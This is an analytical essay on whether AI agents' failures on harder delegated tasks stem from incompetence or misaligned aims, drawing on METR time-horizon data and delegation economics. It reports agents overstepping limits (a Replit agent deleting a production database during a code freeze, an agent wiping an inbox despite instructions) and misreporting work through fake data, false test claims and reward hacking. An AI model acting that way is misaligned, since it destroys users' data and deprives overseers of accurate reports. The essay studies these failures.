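# Rising task difficulty and the incompetence explanation for failures of capable AI

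## The argument and its terms

People now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems whole pieces of work, such as writing a program or running an analysis, and some of the results are wrong. One explanation is incompetence, meaning the system tried to do the job and could not. Another is misalignment, meaning the system was aiming at something other than the job. Incompetence looks like a weaker explanation as AI systems improve, because there is less that they cannot do. A common reply is that people give better systems harder work, so inability continues to cause failures. It matters which explanation is right because making a system more capable fixes incompetence but does not by itself correct a wrong aim.

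Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one and keep every report working, a job that would take a skilled programmer two days. The agent runs overnight, returns code that looks finished, and says in its summary that all the tests pass, but half the reports are wrong. Perhaps the agent misread how two of the old tables fit together and built everything afterwards on that mistake. Or perhaps its training had rewarded tidy summaries, and it stopped work on the reports as soon as it could produce one. The code could be identical either way. If the agent misread the tables, the company can split the job into smaller pieces or wait for a better model, but if it was after a tidy summary, a better model may just write a more convincing one.

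Real failures can be read as incompetence or as the pursuit of a wrong aim. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was several days into building software with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the production database during a freeze on code changes, TechTarget reported. It then produced a false statement that nobody could restore the earlier version. Lemkin wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day" and kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports. A message from the agent described "a catastrophic error in judgment". Lemkin's account suggests a wrong aim and the agent's suggests a blunder, but neither is strong evidence, because Lemkin was inferring a motive from outputs and the agent's account was another output from the system under suspicion.

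### What separates inability from a wrong aim

An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending email, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. A *long-horizon agent* takes many such actions to complete one task. A *delegated task* is work that a person gives an AI system with little or no step-by-step direction.

The distinction between inability and wrong aim follows a definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. That assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or fail to see that an action has a bad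 side effect, and still count as aligned. An assistant who buys apples in the belief that H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning more about H's tastes would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano repeated the definition in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) and added that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want.

In a *competence failure*, the system fails because it was unable to do what the user asked, though it was trying to. In an *alignment failure*, it fails because it was aiming at something other than what the user asked or intended.

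The argument depends heavily on what "trying" means, and Christiano conceded that it is unclear how to apply the word to a machine. He thought it a mistake to infer a system's aim from the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximise it.

Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, defines alignment without referring to motives. In *What is the alignment problem?*, he treats capability as whether a system could do the intended task, and alignment as whether it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Showing that a system is misaligned requires proving that it could have done the task, which is hard when it didn't. Leike gives the example of a customer service representative who fails to answer a question.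 The caller cannot tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has been ordered not to give it.

Judging whether a task was within a system's ability also requires a scale of difficulty. The usual one is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put the horizon of the best models of that time at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They time human experts on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, fit a curve of the agent's success rate against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several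 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements on this scale above 16 hours were unreliable. The billing job, at two working days, is exactly 16 hours long. The problem persists. In the full title of their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

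The ability to do a task also comes in degrees. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent was trying, a failure on one of the mixed tasks is still a competence failure, even though a second attempt might have worked. "Unable" therefore has to include "unable to do it reliably", or the definition would miss many of the failures near the horizon.

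### The claim under challenge

The claim is that competence failures become rarer as capability grows. For any fixed task this is hard to dispute. In an invented example, an old model attempts one task 100 times and fails 30 times through inability and twice through a wrong aim. Its successor, far more capable but no better aligned, fails once through inability and still twice through a wrong aim. Failures have become rare, but the share due to a wrong aim has risen from 2 in 32, or about 6%, to 2 in 3. On this reasoning, people should grow more suspicious of each failure as models get better.

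Some alignment researchers extend this reasoning to systems far more capable than people. They sort problems by the system's capability, from below human level to far above it, and at the highest level they exclude any problem that amounts to incompetence. A superintelligent system would not misunderstand what people want, since it could answer any well-posed question about human values better than people can. It would still be ignorant of some things, but it would know which ones. Unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while trying things out, would also disappear with enough competence, because a system that notices its experiments are dangerous has its own reasons to find safer ones. Harmful side effects would remain, because a system can understand that people object to a side effect and still cause it if its goal gives it no reason to stop.

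Google DeepMind's safety researchers hold a more practical version of this view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising it. An agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. The researchers leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They list "improving AI capabilities" as one of four remedies for mistakes.

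Shah and colleagues' position concerns only harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, which excludes failures like a broken billing system. Their definition of a mistake covers only a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, so it poorly fits a run that goes wrong gradually over hundreds of actions. They also count a system as misaligned if training has taught it to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good, whereas Christiano's definition allows for an aligned system that has made a moral error.

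Reasoning about the limit can hide whether a system's wisdom keeps pace with its power. Imagine a prudent system with power *x* and wisdom *x*², and a reckless one with power *x* and wisdom √*x*. As *x* grows without bound, both become arbitrarily powerful and arbitrarily wise, so in the limit they look alike. But the ratio of wisdom to power grows as *x* in the prudent system and shrinks as 1/√*x* in the reckless one, so the reckless system gets worse at handling its power even as it gets wiser. Whether a system fails depends on how its ability compares with the difficulty of its task, and that comparison is lost in a limit where every ability is infinite.

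### The reply from harder tasks

The reply accepts that competence failures fade on a fixed task, and denies that the task stays fixed:

1. People choose tasks near the limit of what the system can do.
2. Near that limit, systems often fail because they are unable to do the task.
3. So inability remains a live explanation of a given failure, however capable the system is.

Suppose a model's time horizon rises from one hour to eight. Failures will become rare for a user who keeps assigning one-hour tasks, but a user who moves up to eight-hour tasks will still see about half of them fail. Real users will end up somewhere between these two, depending on how much they gain from a success and lose from a failure.

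Premise 1 is a claim about people, and writers on AI tend to assume it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) open *The Hot Mess of AI* by saying that people entrust AI with "more general and consequential tasks" as it becomes more capable, and they mention software, bail decisions and news feeds as places where people already rely on it. Leike expects smarter models to take on harder tasks and economic pressure to put them in charge of valuable ones. These statements do not quite establish the premise, because a consequential task can be easy, and the argument needs tasks that are hard for the system that gets them.

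Success on an easier task can lead people to trust an AI with a harder one. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, tried out an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and it worked. That success made the harder task seem safe to hand over, so Yue let the agent work on the real inbox. According to Goldman (2026), it deleted the entire inbox, ignoring instructions to pause and ask for confirmation first, and Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". One case cannot show how often people do this, and even here the cause of the failure is unclear, because the agent may have lost track of the instructions or given them too little weight.

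A more sweeping version of the reply extends it to superintelligence. Its proponents argue that there is always a harder set of problems to fail at, and that people learn to do new things mostly by trying them, getting them wrong and recording what happened. A superintelligent system attempting something radically new would have no such record, so they expect it to make mistakes that humans could not recognise, let alone correct. They see this as a reason for more worry, since a system working on very advanced physics could kill everyone by accident.

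Critics have two good answers. First, existing human writing may contain far more usable skill than anyone has extracted, and a system that builds accurate simulations can make its mistakes in them, where they do little harm. Second, mistakes at the frontier may matter little elsewhere. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, which did not reduce the advantage humans hold over chimpanzees. The appeal to rising difficulty also covers only failures like Wiles's, at the edge of a system's ability, and doesn't explain why a very capable system would fail at something easy. And even if harder problems exist, people may not assign them. A firm that uses AI to check invoices may have no harder invoices to give it.

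Premise 2 needs evidence about why systems fail as well as how often. It looks almost true by definition, since a system fails half the time at its 50% horizon, but the horizon doesn't show what causes those failures. Some failures near it could be cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score or appears to succeed by a route the task-setter did not intend. METR has people and software check its runs for reward hacking before it publishes a result, which would be pointless if every failure on a hard task were a genuine attempt that fell short. Hägele and colleagues describe the alternatives as systematic pursuit of a goal nobody intended and "nonsensical actions that do not further any goal", and they repeat the same tasks many times to see which is more common.

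### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion the argument might support is that very capable systems still sometimes fail through incompetence. That conclusion requires only a few people who assign tasks at the edge of what the systems can do, and a few honest failures on those tasks. Hardly anyone disputes it. Shah and colleagues list remedies for mistakes, so they must expect some.

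A stronger conclusion is that competence failures remain a large share of all failures. In the invented example, users might give the successor model harder work until it again fails 30 times in 100 through inability. If it still fails only twice through a wrong aim, inability accounts for 94% of the failures, which restores the old balance. But hard tasks may also lead a system to take shortcuts and fake results. If failures through a wrong aim rise to 20, the share due to inability drops to 60%, even though users behave exactly as premise 1 describes. Neither premise covers how often alignment failures occur on hard tasks, so the premises alone don't determine the share.

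People usually want to draw an even stronger conclusion, that one particular failure was a competence failure. For that, the share of failures due to incompetence is a starting estimate, which the details of the run can overturn. In Lemkin's case, inability could explain the bugs, but it is a weaker explanation for the fake reports that hid them. The agent could easily have been unable to fix the software and then covered that up, which would make the failure both a capability problem and an alignment problem in Leike's terms. The company with the broken billing reports is in the same position. The difficulty of the job makes an honest failure plausible, but the company would learn more by finding out whether the agent ever ran the tests it reported as passing.

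## Why better systems are given harder tasks

The harder-tasks reply works only if people keep choosing work near the limit of what their AI systems can do. A simple cost-benefit calculation shows why they might and when they wouldn't.

### When delegating pays

Suppose a user gains *V* if the system completes a task, loses *L* if it fails, and pays *k* to check the result in either case. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, delegating is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *k* on average. That beats leaving the task undone when

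*p* > (*L* + *k*) / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose a good report is worth 100 points to the user, checking any report takes 10 points of effort, and a bad report does 50 points of harm. The user should delegate once the system's chance of success exceeds 60/150, or 40%. If a bad report does 300 points of harm, perhaps because it goes to a regulator, the threshold rises to 310/400, or 77.5%. A good alternative also raises the threshold. If the user could write the report unaided and come out 40 points ahead, the first threshold rises from 40% to 67%.

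A better system has a higher *p* on every task, so tasks that used to fall short of the threshold now clear it. If systems improve gradually, each newly delegated task only just clears it and fails at a rate close to one minus the threshold, or (*V* − *k*)/(*V* + *L*). In the two examples, that rate is 60% and 22.5%. It depends on the stakes and not on the system's ability, which only determines which tasks are at the threshold. But a sudden leap in ability brings in a batch of new tasks at once, and the system may clear the threshold comfortably on many of them.

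### Task length and the success curve

How far users can move up depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve that METR's researchers fitted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. For a given *b*, only the ratio *t*/*h* matters. This ratio is the task's *relative difficulty*.

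Estimates of *b* vary. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about a quarter of their 50% horizon, which corresponds to *b* = 1. The figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply lower values. There, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, so *b* is about 0.6. An alternative fit with one slope for all models implies about 0.84. The common slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes for each model did, which gives some support for holding *b* fixed while *h* grows.

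Suppose *b* is 2/3 and the horizon rises from one hour to twelve. A user who keeps assigning one-hour tasks sees the failure rate fall from 50% to about 16%. A user who moves up to four-hour tasks sees a rate of about 32%, which is roughly half the improvement. The rate stays at 50% only if task length grows in proportion to the horizon, which here means moving up to twelve-hour tasks.

Combining the curve with the threshold gives the longest task worth delegating. The table keeps *V* at 100 and *k* at 10 for all task lengths.

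| Loss from a failure (*L*) | Success rate needed | Longest task, 1-hour horizon | Longest task, 12-hour horizon | Failure rate on that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 1 h 50 min | 22 h | 60% |
| 300 | 77.5% | 9 min | 1 h 53 min | 22.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.1% | 3 s | 37 s | 0.9% |

In each row the longest task grows twelvefold and its failure rate does not change. Longer tasks are usually worth more, and failing at them usually loses more, but if *V*, *L* and *k* all grow in proportion, the threshold does not change. However, *k*, the cost of checking, may well grow faster than *V* and *L*. A job with *V* = 1,200 and *L* = 600 has a threshold of 40% if checking costs 120, and of 56% if checking costs 400. Users who find long outputs hard to check will therefore assign shorter tasks than those in the table.

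### The hardest task and the average task

The table shows the hardest task a user would delegate, but most delegated work is easier. Suppose a user with a 40% threshold has five jobs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. At a one-hour horizon, only the shortest is worth delegating, and it fails half the time. At a twelve-hour horizon, all five are worth delegating. The 16-hour job then fails about 55% of the time, but the average failure rate is 34%. If the user has ten one-hour jobs and one of each of the others, the average is 22%.

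The hardest tasks that users delegate can fail as often as ever while the typical task becomes much less likely to fail. The average failure rate would stay the same only if the whole mix of tasks grew longer along with the length of task that AI systems can complete, and users have little reason to stop delegating short tasks that now go well.

Users may also learn which tasks to avoid. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its horizon. A user who recognised these tasks and didn't assign them would see about a quarter of the remaining tasks fail instead of half, assuming that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks with mixed results. The curve treats all tasks of the same length alike, so it overstates failures for users who have learned which ones to avoid.

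Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from a US government list of occupational tasks. A tenfold increase in length multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.3, compared with about 2.9 in METR's original data and 4.6 with *b* = 2/3. In roughly half of the job families, including law and healthcare support, length had no statistically detectable effect.

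With a curve that flat, users would have to give models much longer tasks for the failure rate to stay the same. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Tasks would have had to become almost 50 times longer over those 15 months to cancel out the improvement, and it is hard to believe that many people's tasks grew that much.

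Users can make a task harder without making it longer, though, by expecting better work. The graders judged 60% of answers usable without edits, but judged only 27% to be better than an average worker's. A user who moves from the first standard to the second sees failures rise from 40% to 73% on the same tasks. In the survey, each model got all the information it needed in one prompt and could write at most 700 words, so METR's steeper curve is probably the better guide for an agent editing files overnight.

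### Precedents in human work

People have absorbed gains in capability and safety before, and the record gives some idea of how completely they do it.

The broadest claim comes from cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), David Woods states a "law of stretched systems", under which "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity" and people use any improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. He credits the idea to earlier researchers, including Jens Rasmussen. His main example comes from a review of equipment used in the Gulf War. Designers had meant much of it to reduce operators' fatigue and simplify their work, but commanders used the advances to demand that operators do more, faster and in more complex ways.

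Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, describe a hospital operation that staff cancelled after the patient was under anaesthetic. The patient would need an intensive-care bed afterwards, and staff had got used to starting surgery before one was free, expecting that one would open up in time. This time the patient due to leave intensive care got worse and stayed. In their model, cost and workload push an organisation towards the point where accidents happen, and each time it oversteps its safety margin without an accident, the margin tends to move closer to that point. They warn that this drift may cancel the safety gains people expect from information technology.

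Cook and Rasmussen also describe an exception. Commercial aviation and nuclear power keep their margins fairly fixed, usually under close regulation, and introduce new technology very carefully. They concede that there are few research results in the area, and Woods's law rests on observational studies, so neither source shows how much of a typical improvement gets used up. Stretching a system can also mean giving it more work instead of harder work. A firm that uses a better model to run ten times as many one-hour jobs is working at full capacity, but each job is less likely to fail than before.

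Economists have tried to measure the effect in road safety. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence that drivers took more risks afterwards, which is called risk compensation. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled that his research assistant had estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. If AI users compensated as fully, task length would keep up with the horizon and the failure rate would never fall.

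Later studies mostly found much less compensation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited other research in which belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no sign of compensation. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use saved lives, though fewer than officially estimated, and found no significant support for compensation. A 2023 replication of that study, which FORRT records as successful, linked the stricter kind of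 belt law to a 5 to 9% drop in deaths among vehicle occupants.

The idea still has support. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observe that most earlier tests found some compensation, although those tests used aggregate data, which cannot show what individual drivers did. The clearest case of full compensation comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

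The difference between racing drivers and commuters fits the threshold calculation, because a racing driver gains a great deal from going faster and a commuter saves only a few minutes. By analogy, the users most likely to give a better model harder tasks are those with the most to gain from them, such as research groups and software start-ups.

The calculation also predicts risk compensation when users reduce the loss from failure. If a company installs reliable backups and *L* falls from 300 to 50, the threshold drops from 77.5% to 40%, so the failure rate on the hardest tasks worth delegating rises from 22.5% to 60%. The company would be better off even though its agents would fail more often.

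In both of these precedents people can know roughly what they are doing, whereas the Peter principle describes a mistake. It holds that organisations promote people for doing well in their present job, until they reach a job they do badly. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested this on sales workers at 131 firms by asking whether firms promote the best salespeople or the best potential managers, who are not always the same people. The evidence was consistent with the principle. Their data covered 38,843 workers, 1,553 of whom became managers, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019).

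Firms might have good reason to promote this way because, as Fin24 explains, the hope of promotion may make salespeople work harder. That could outweigh the harm done by some poor managers, although firms could also reward sales directly. Users have no such reason to give AI systems harder tasks, since a model does not work harder in the hope of getting one. But users can make the same error of judging fitness for a new task by success at an old one, as Summer Yue did with the test inbox. A user with a threshold of 40% who thinks *p* is 60% when it is really 20% will delegate and see four failures in five, while a rational user with the same threshold would accept at most three in five. Users can correct this mistake more easily than a firm can demote a manager, because they can take the task back after a few bad results.

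### Delegating to a system whose aims are uncertain

The threshold uses a single probability of success and a single cost of failure. This is a serious simplification if some failures come from pursuing a wrong aim and cost far more than ordinary mistakes. Suppose *V* is 100, checking costs 10, a mistake costs 50 and a wrong-aim failure costs 1,000. A system that succeeds 70% of the time, makes mistakes 28% of the time and pursues a wrong aim 2% of the time is worth using, with an average return of 26. With the same success rate but 25% mistakes and 5% wrong-aim failures, the average return is −2.5.

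*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses this sort of choice formally. A human principal must decide whether to let an agent choose on her behalf, without being sure of its beliefs or values. The decision depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its *reach*, meaning the problems and options open to it.

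Delegating every possible decision to an agent is provably very hard to justify, and few real systems would meet the conditions for it. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must trust it totally, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If its values may differ from hers, the condition is stricter. Once she knows what the agent believes and wants, it must prefer one action to another whenever she does.

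Delegating a particular kind of work requires much less. The principal compares how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would do, by her standards, on the problems it would face. In one example, Alice can choose whether to open any of three boxes with uncertain payoffs. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two boxes that never lose money. Averaged over the available boxes, Alice makes about 0.67 per box and Bob makes 1.9. Alice should delegate, and would still do better by delegating if Bob kept 1 from every box.

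Better information does not always make up for distorted judgement. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so Alice makes 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that are not in the box before choosing, but his payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should make this decision herself.

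This framework makes the reply from harder tasks more plausible but less reassuring. Reach grows as systems improve, so users have good reason to give them work they couldn't do themselves. But the same reasoning can also lead users to prefer a capable system with somewhat wrong aims over a well-aligned one that can do less. A sensible user's decision to give a system a hard task is therefore weak evidence that its aims were right, and if the system fails, either incompetence or wrong aims could be the explanation. The framework assumes that both parties have coherent beliefs and maximise expected utility, which the authors accept may not hold for neural networks. It also doesn't estimate how accurate or aligned any real system is.

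### What would stop users moving up

When stakes are high, users delegate tasks well below a system's limit. In the last row of the table, where the loss from a failure is 100 times the value of a success, a system with a twelve-hour horizon is fit only for tasks that take a person 37 seconds or less. Even 37 seconds is probably too long, because METR notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. One of its alternative curves caps success at 99.5% for this reason. Under that cap, a loss of 20,000 would rule out delegating any task. Competence failures would then be rare in such work because nobody would delegate it.

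Regulation can keep systems on the same tasks even when users would gain by giving them harder ones, as it does in aviation. Mertens and colleagues measured what models can do when they have all the relevant information, but they note that supplying that information in a real workplace may be expensive or against the rules. They add that the cost of fitting a model into existing work could deter smaller firms in particular.

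Habit and professional caution both limit how much harder tasks become as systems improve. LeadDev's *When you should delegate to AI (and when you shouldn't)* (2026) advises software engineers to delegate only work that is verifiable, low-risk, boring and easy to define as done. Engineers who follow this advice choose tasks for clarity and safety, so a better model has little effect on their choices and fails less often. The advice could still allow longer tasks if better tools made them easier to verify.

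Finally, users may run out of harder tasks worth doing. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, 98% of the tasks took a person between about six minutes and five days. Suppose the longest job in a firm takes 40 hours. On the curve with *b* = 2/3, the failure rate on that job is about 18% once the horizon reaches 400 hours, and it keeps falling as the horizon grows. The firm cannot create a harder task by bundling short jobs together, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A harder task would need later steps that depend on earlier ones, as in designing a new billing system rather than moving the old one's records.

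## Whether delegated tasks have kept pace with capability

Delegated work would keep failing as often as before only if people lengthened their tasks as fast as the time horizon grows. METR has measured that growth. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on what people ask agents to do, but little of it gives task length in hours of human work, so it takes some guesswork to tell whether tasks have lengthened as fast as the time horizon has grown.

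### How METR measures a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

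Staff then try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix any failures the software causes. The model gets six independent runs at every task in the main set. Staff then check that it had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Finally, they fit the success curve. A model that succeeds on five-sixths of its runs at one-hour tasks and one-sixth at 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of about four hours, the midpoint between one and 16 hours on the curve's logarithmic scale.

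### The trend since 2025

METR's 2025 paper used 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In early 2026 METR released an enlarged version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. For the whole period since 2019, METR found the same doubling time as before, about seven months. Recent growth looked faster than it had with the original tasks. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

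Some of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 min to 6.9 min |
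| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The others come from the Time Horizon 1.1 release, before METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

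Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing an account in The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

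A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old doubling time of seven months. A user who assigned four-hour jobs in November 2025 would have to assign 40-hour jobs a year later to keep relative difficulty constant.

### How much the criticisms matter

Whether tasks have kept pace depends on how fast the horizon grows. The horizon's actual length is much less certain, so it is harder to tell whether users are working near the limit.

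One weakness is that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would hide some of the recent growth.

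Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, suspects the opposite error, that the graph overstates how fast horizons are growing. METR recruited its human testers largely through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most were unlikely to win. The testers also lacked experience of the particular tasks, and when METR compared such testers with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin argues that specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the true growth is slower than the graph shows. He also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the main set have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

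Much of the trend would survive Witkin's argument about specialists, although he concludes that the graph is beyond saving. Suppose a specialist would take as long as METR's testers on a one-minute task but only a fifth as long on a ten-hour task. Measured in specialists' time, growth from one minute to ten hours would become growth from one minute to two hours, or about seven doublings instead of nine. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.8 months, and the horizon would still grow more than fivefold in a year.

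*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026), a statistical re-analysis, raises a problem with relative difficulty itself. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore makes a user's tasks only slightly harder for the AI, while moving from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, makes them much harder. Nguyen and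 Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work because they are self-contained, whereas people doing real jobs rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of their own systems. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. METR also mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do within a year or two, and these may not resemble the work people give agents.

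In-house figures from OpenAI and Google suggest a large gap between test tasks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time at each company with METR-style estimates for the same models. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply a length of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI. He also found that this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

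Naam derived his METR-style estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, so they are not METR measurements. Some of the gap may also come from METR's statistical method. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores how much harder some tasks of that length are. Correcting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Real requests may also be vague or impossible, and failures on those would shorten the measured length without showing that the agent cannot do long tasks.

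Even a much smaller gap than Naam's would matter, because people could be delegating real work close to the limit of what models can do while appearing far below that limit on METR's scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Evidently, some tasks in ordinary workplaces are still too hard for the best models.

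### How long people let agents run

The most detailed public data on use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measures the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

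The longest turns therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, roughly the same rate as a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Run time is a poor proxy for difficulty, though, so this match does not show that the heaviest users' tasks kept pace with capability. A faster model finishes the same task sooner, and so does an agent that splits the work among several copies of itself. One of Anthropic's settings makes a model produce output 2.5 times as fast. Turns can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to difficulty, as when an agent gets stuck. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic examined, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

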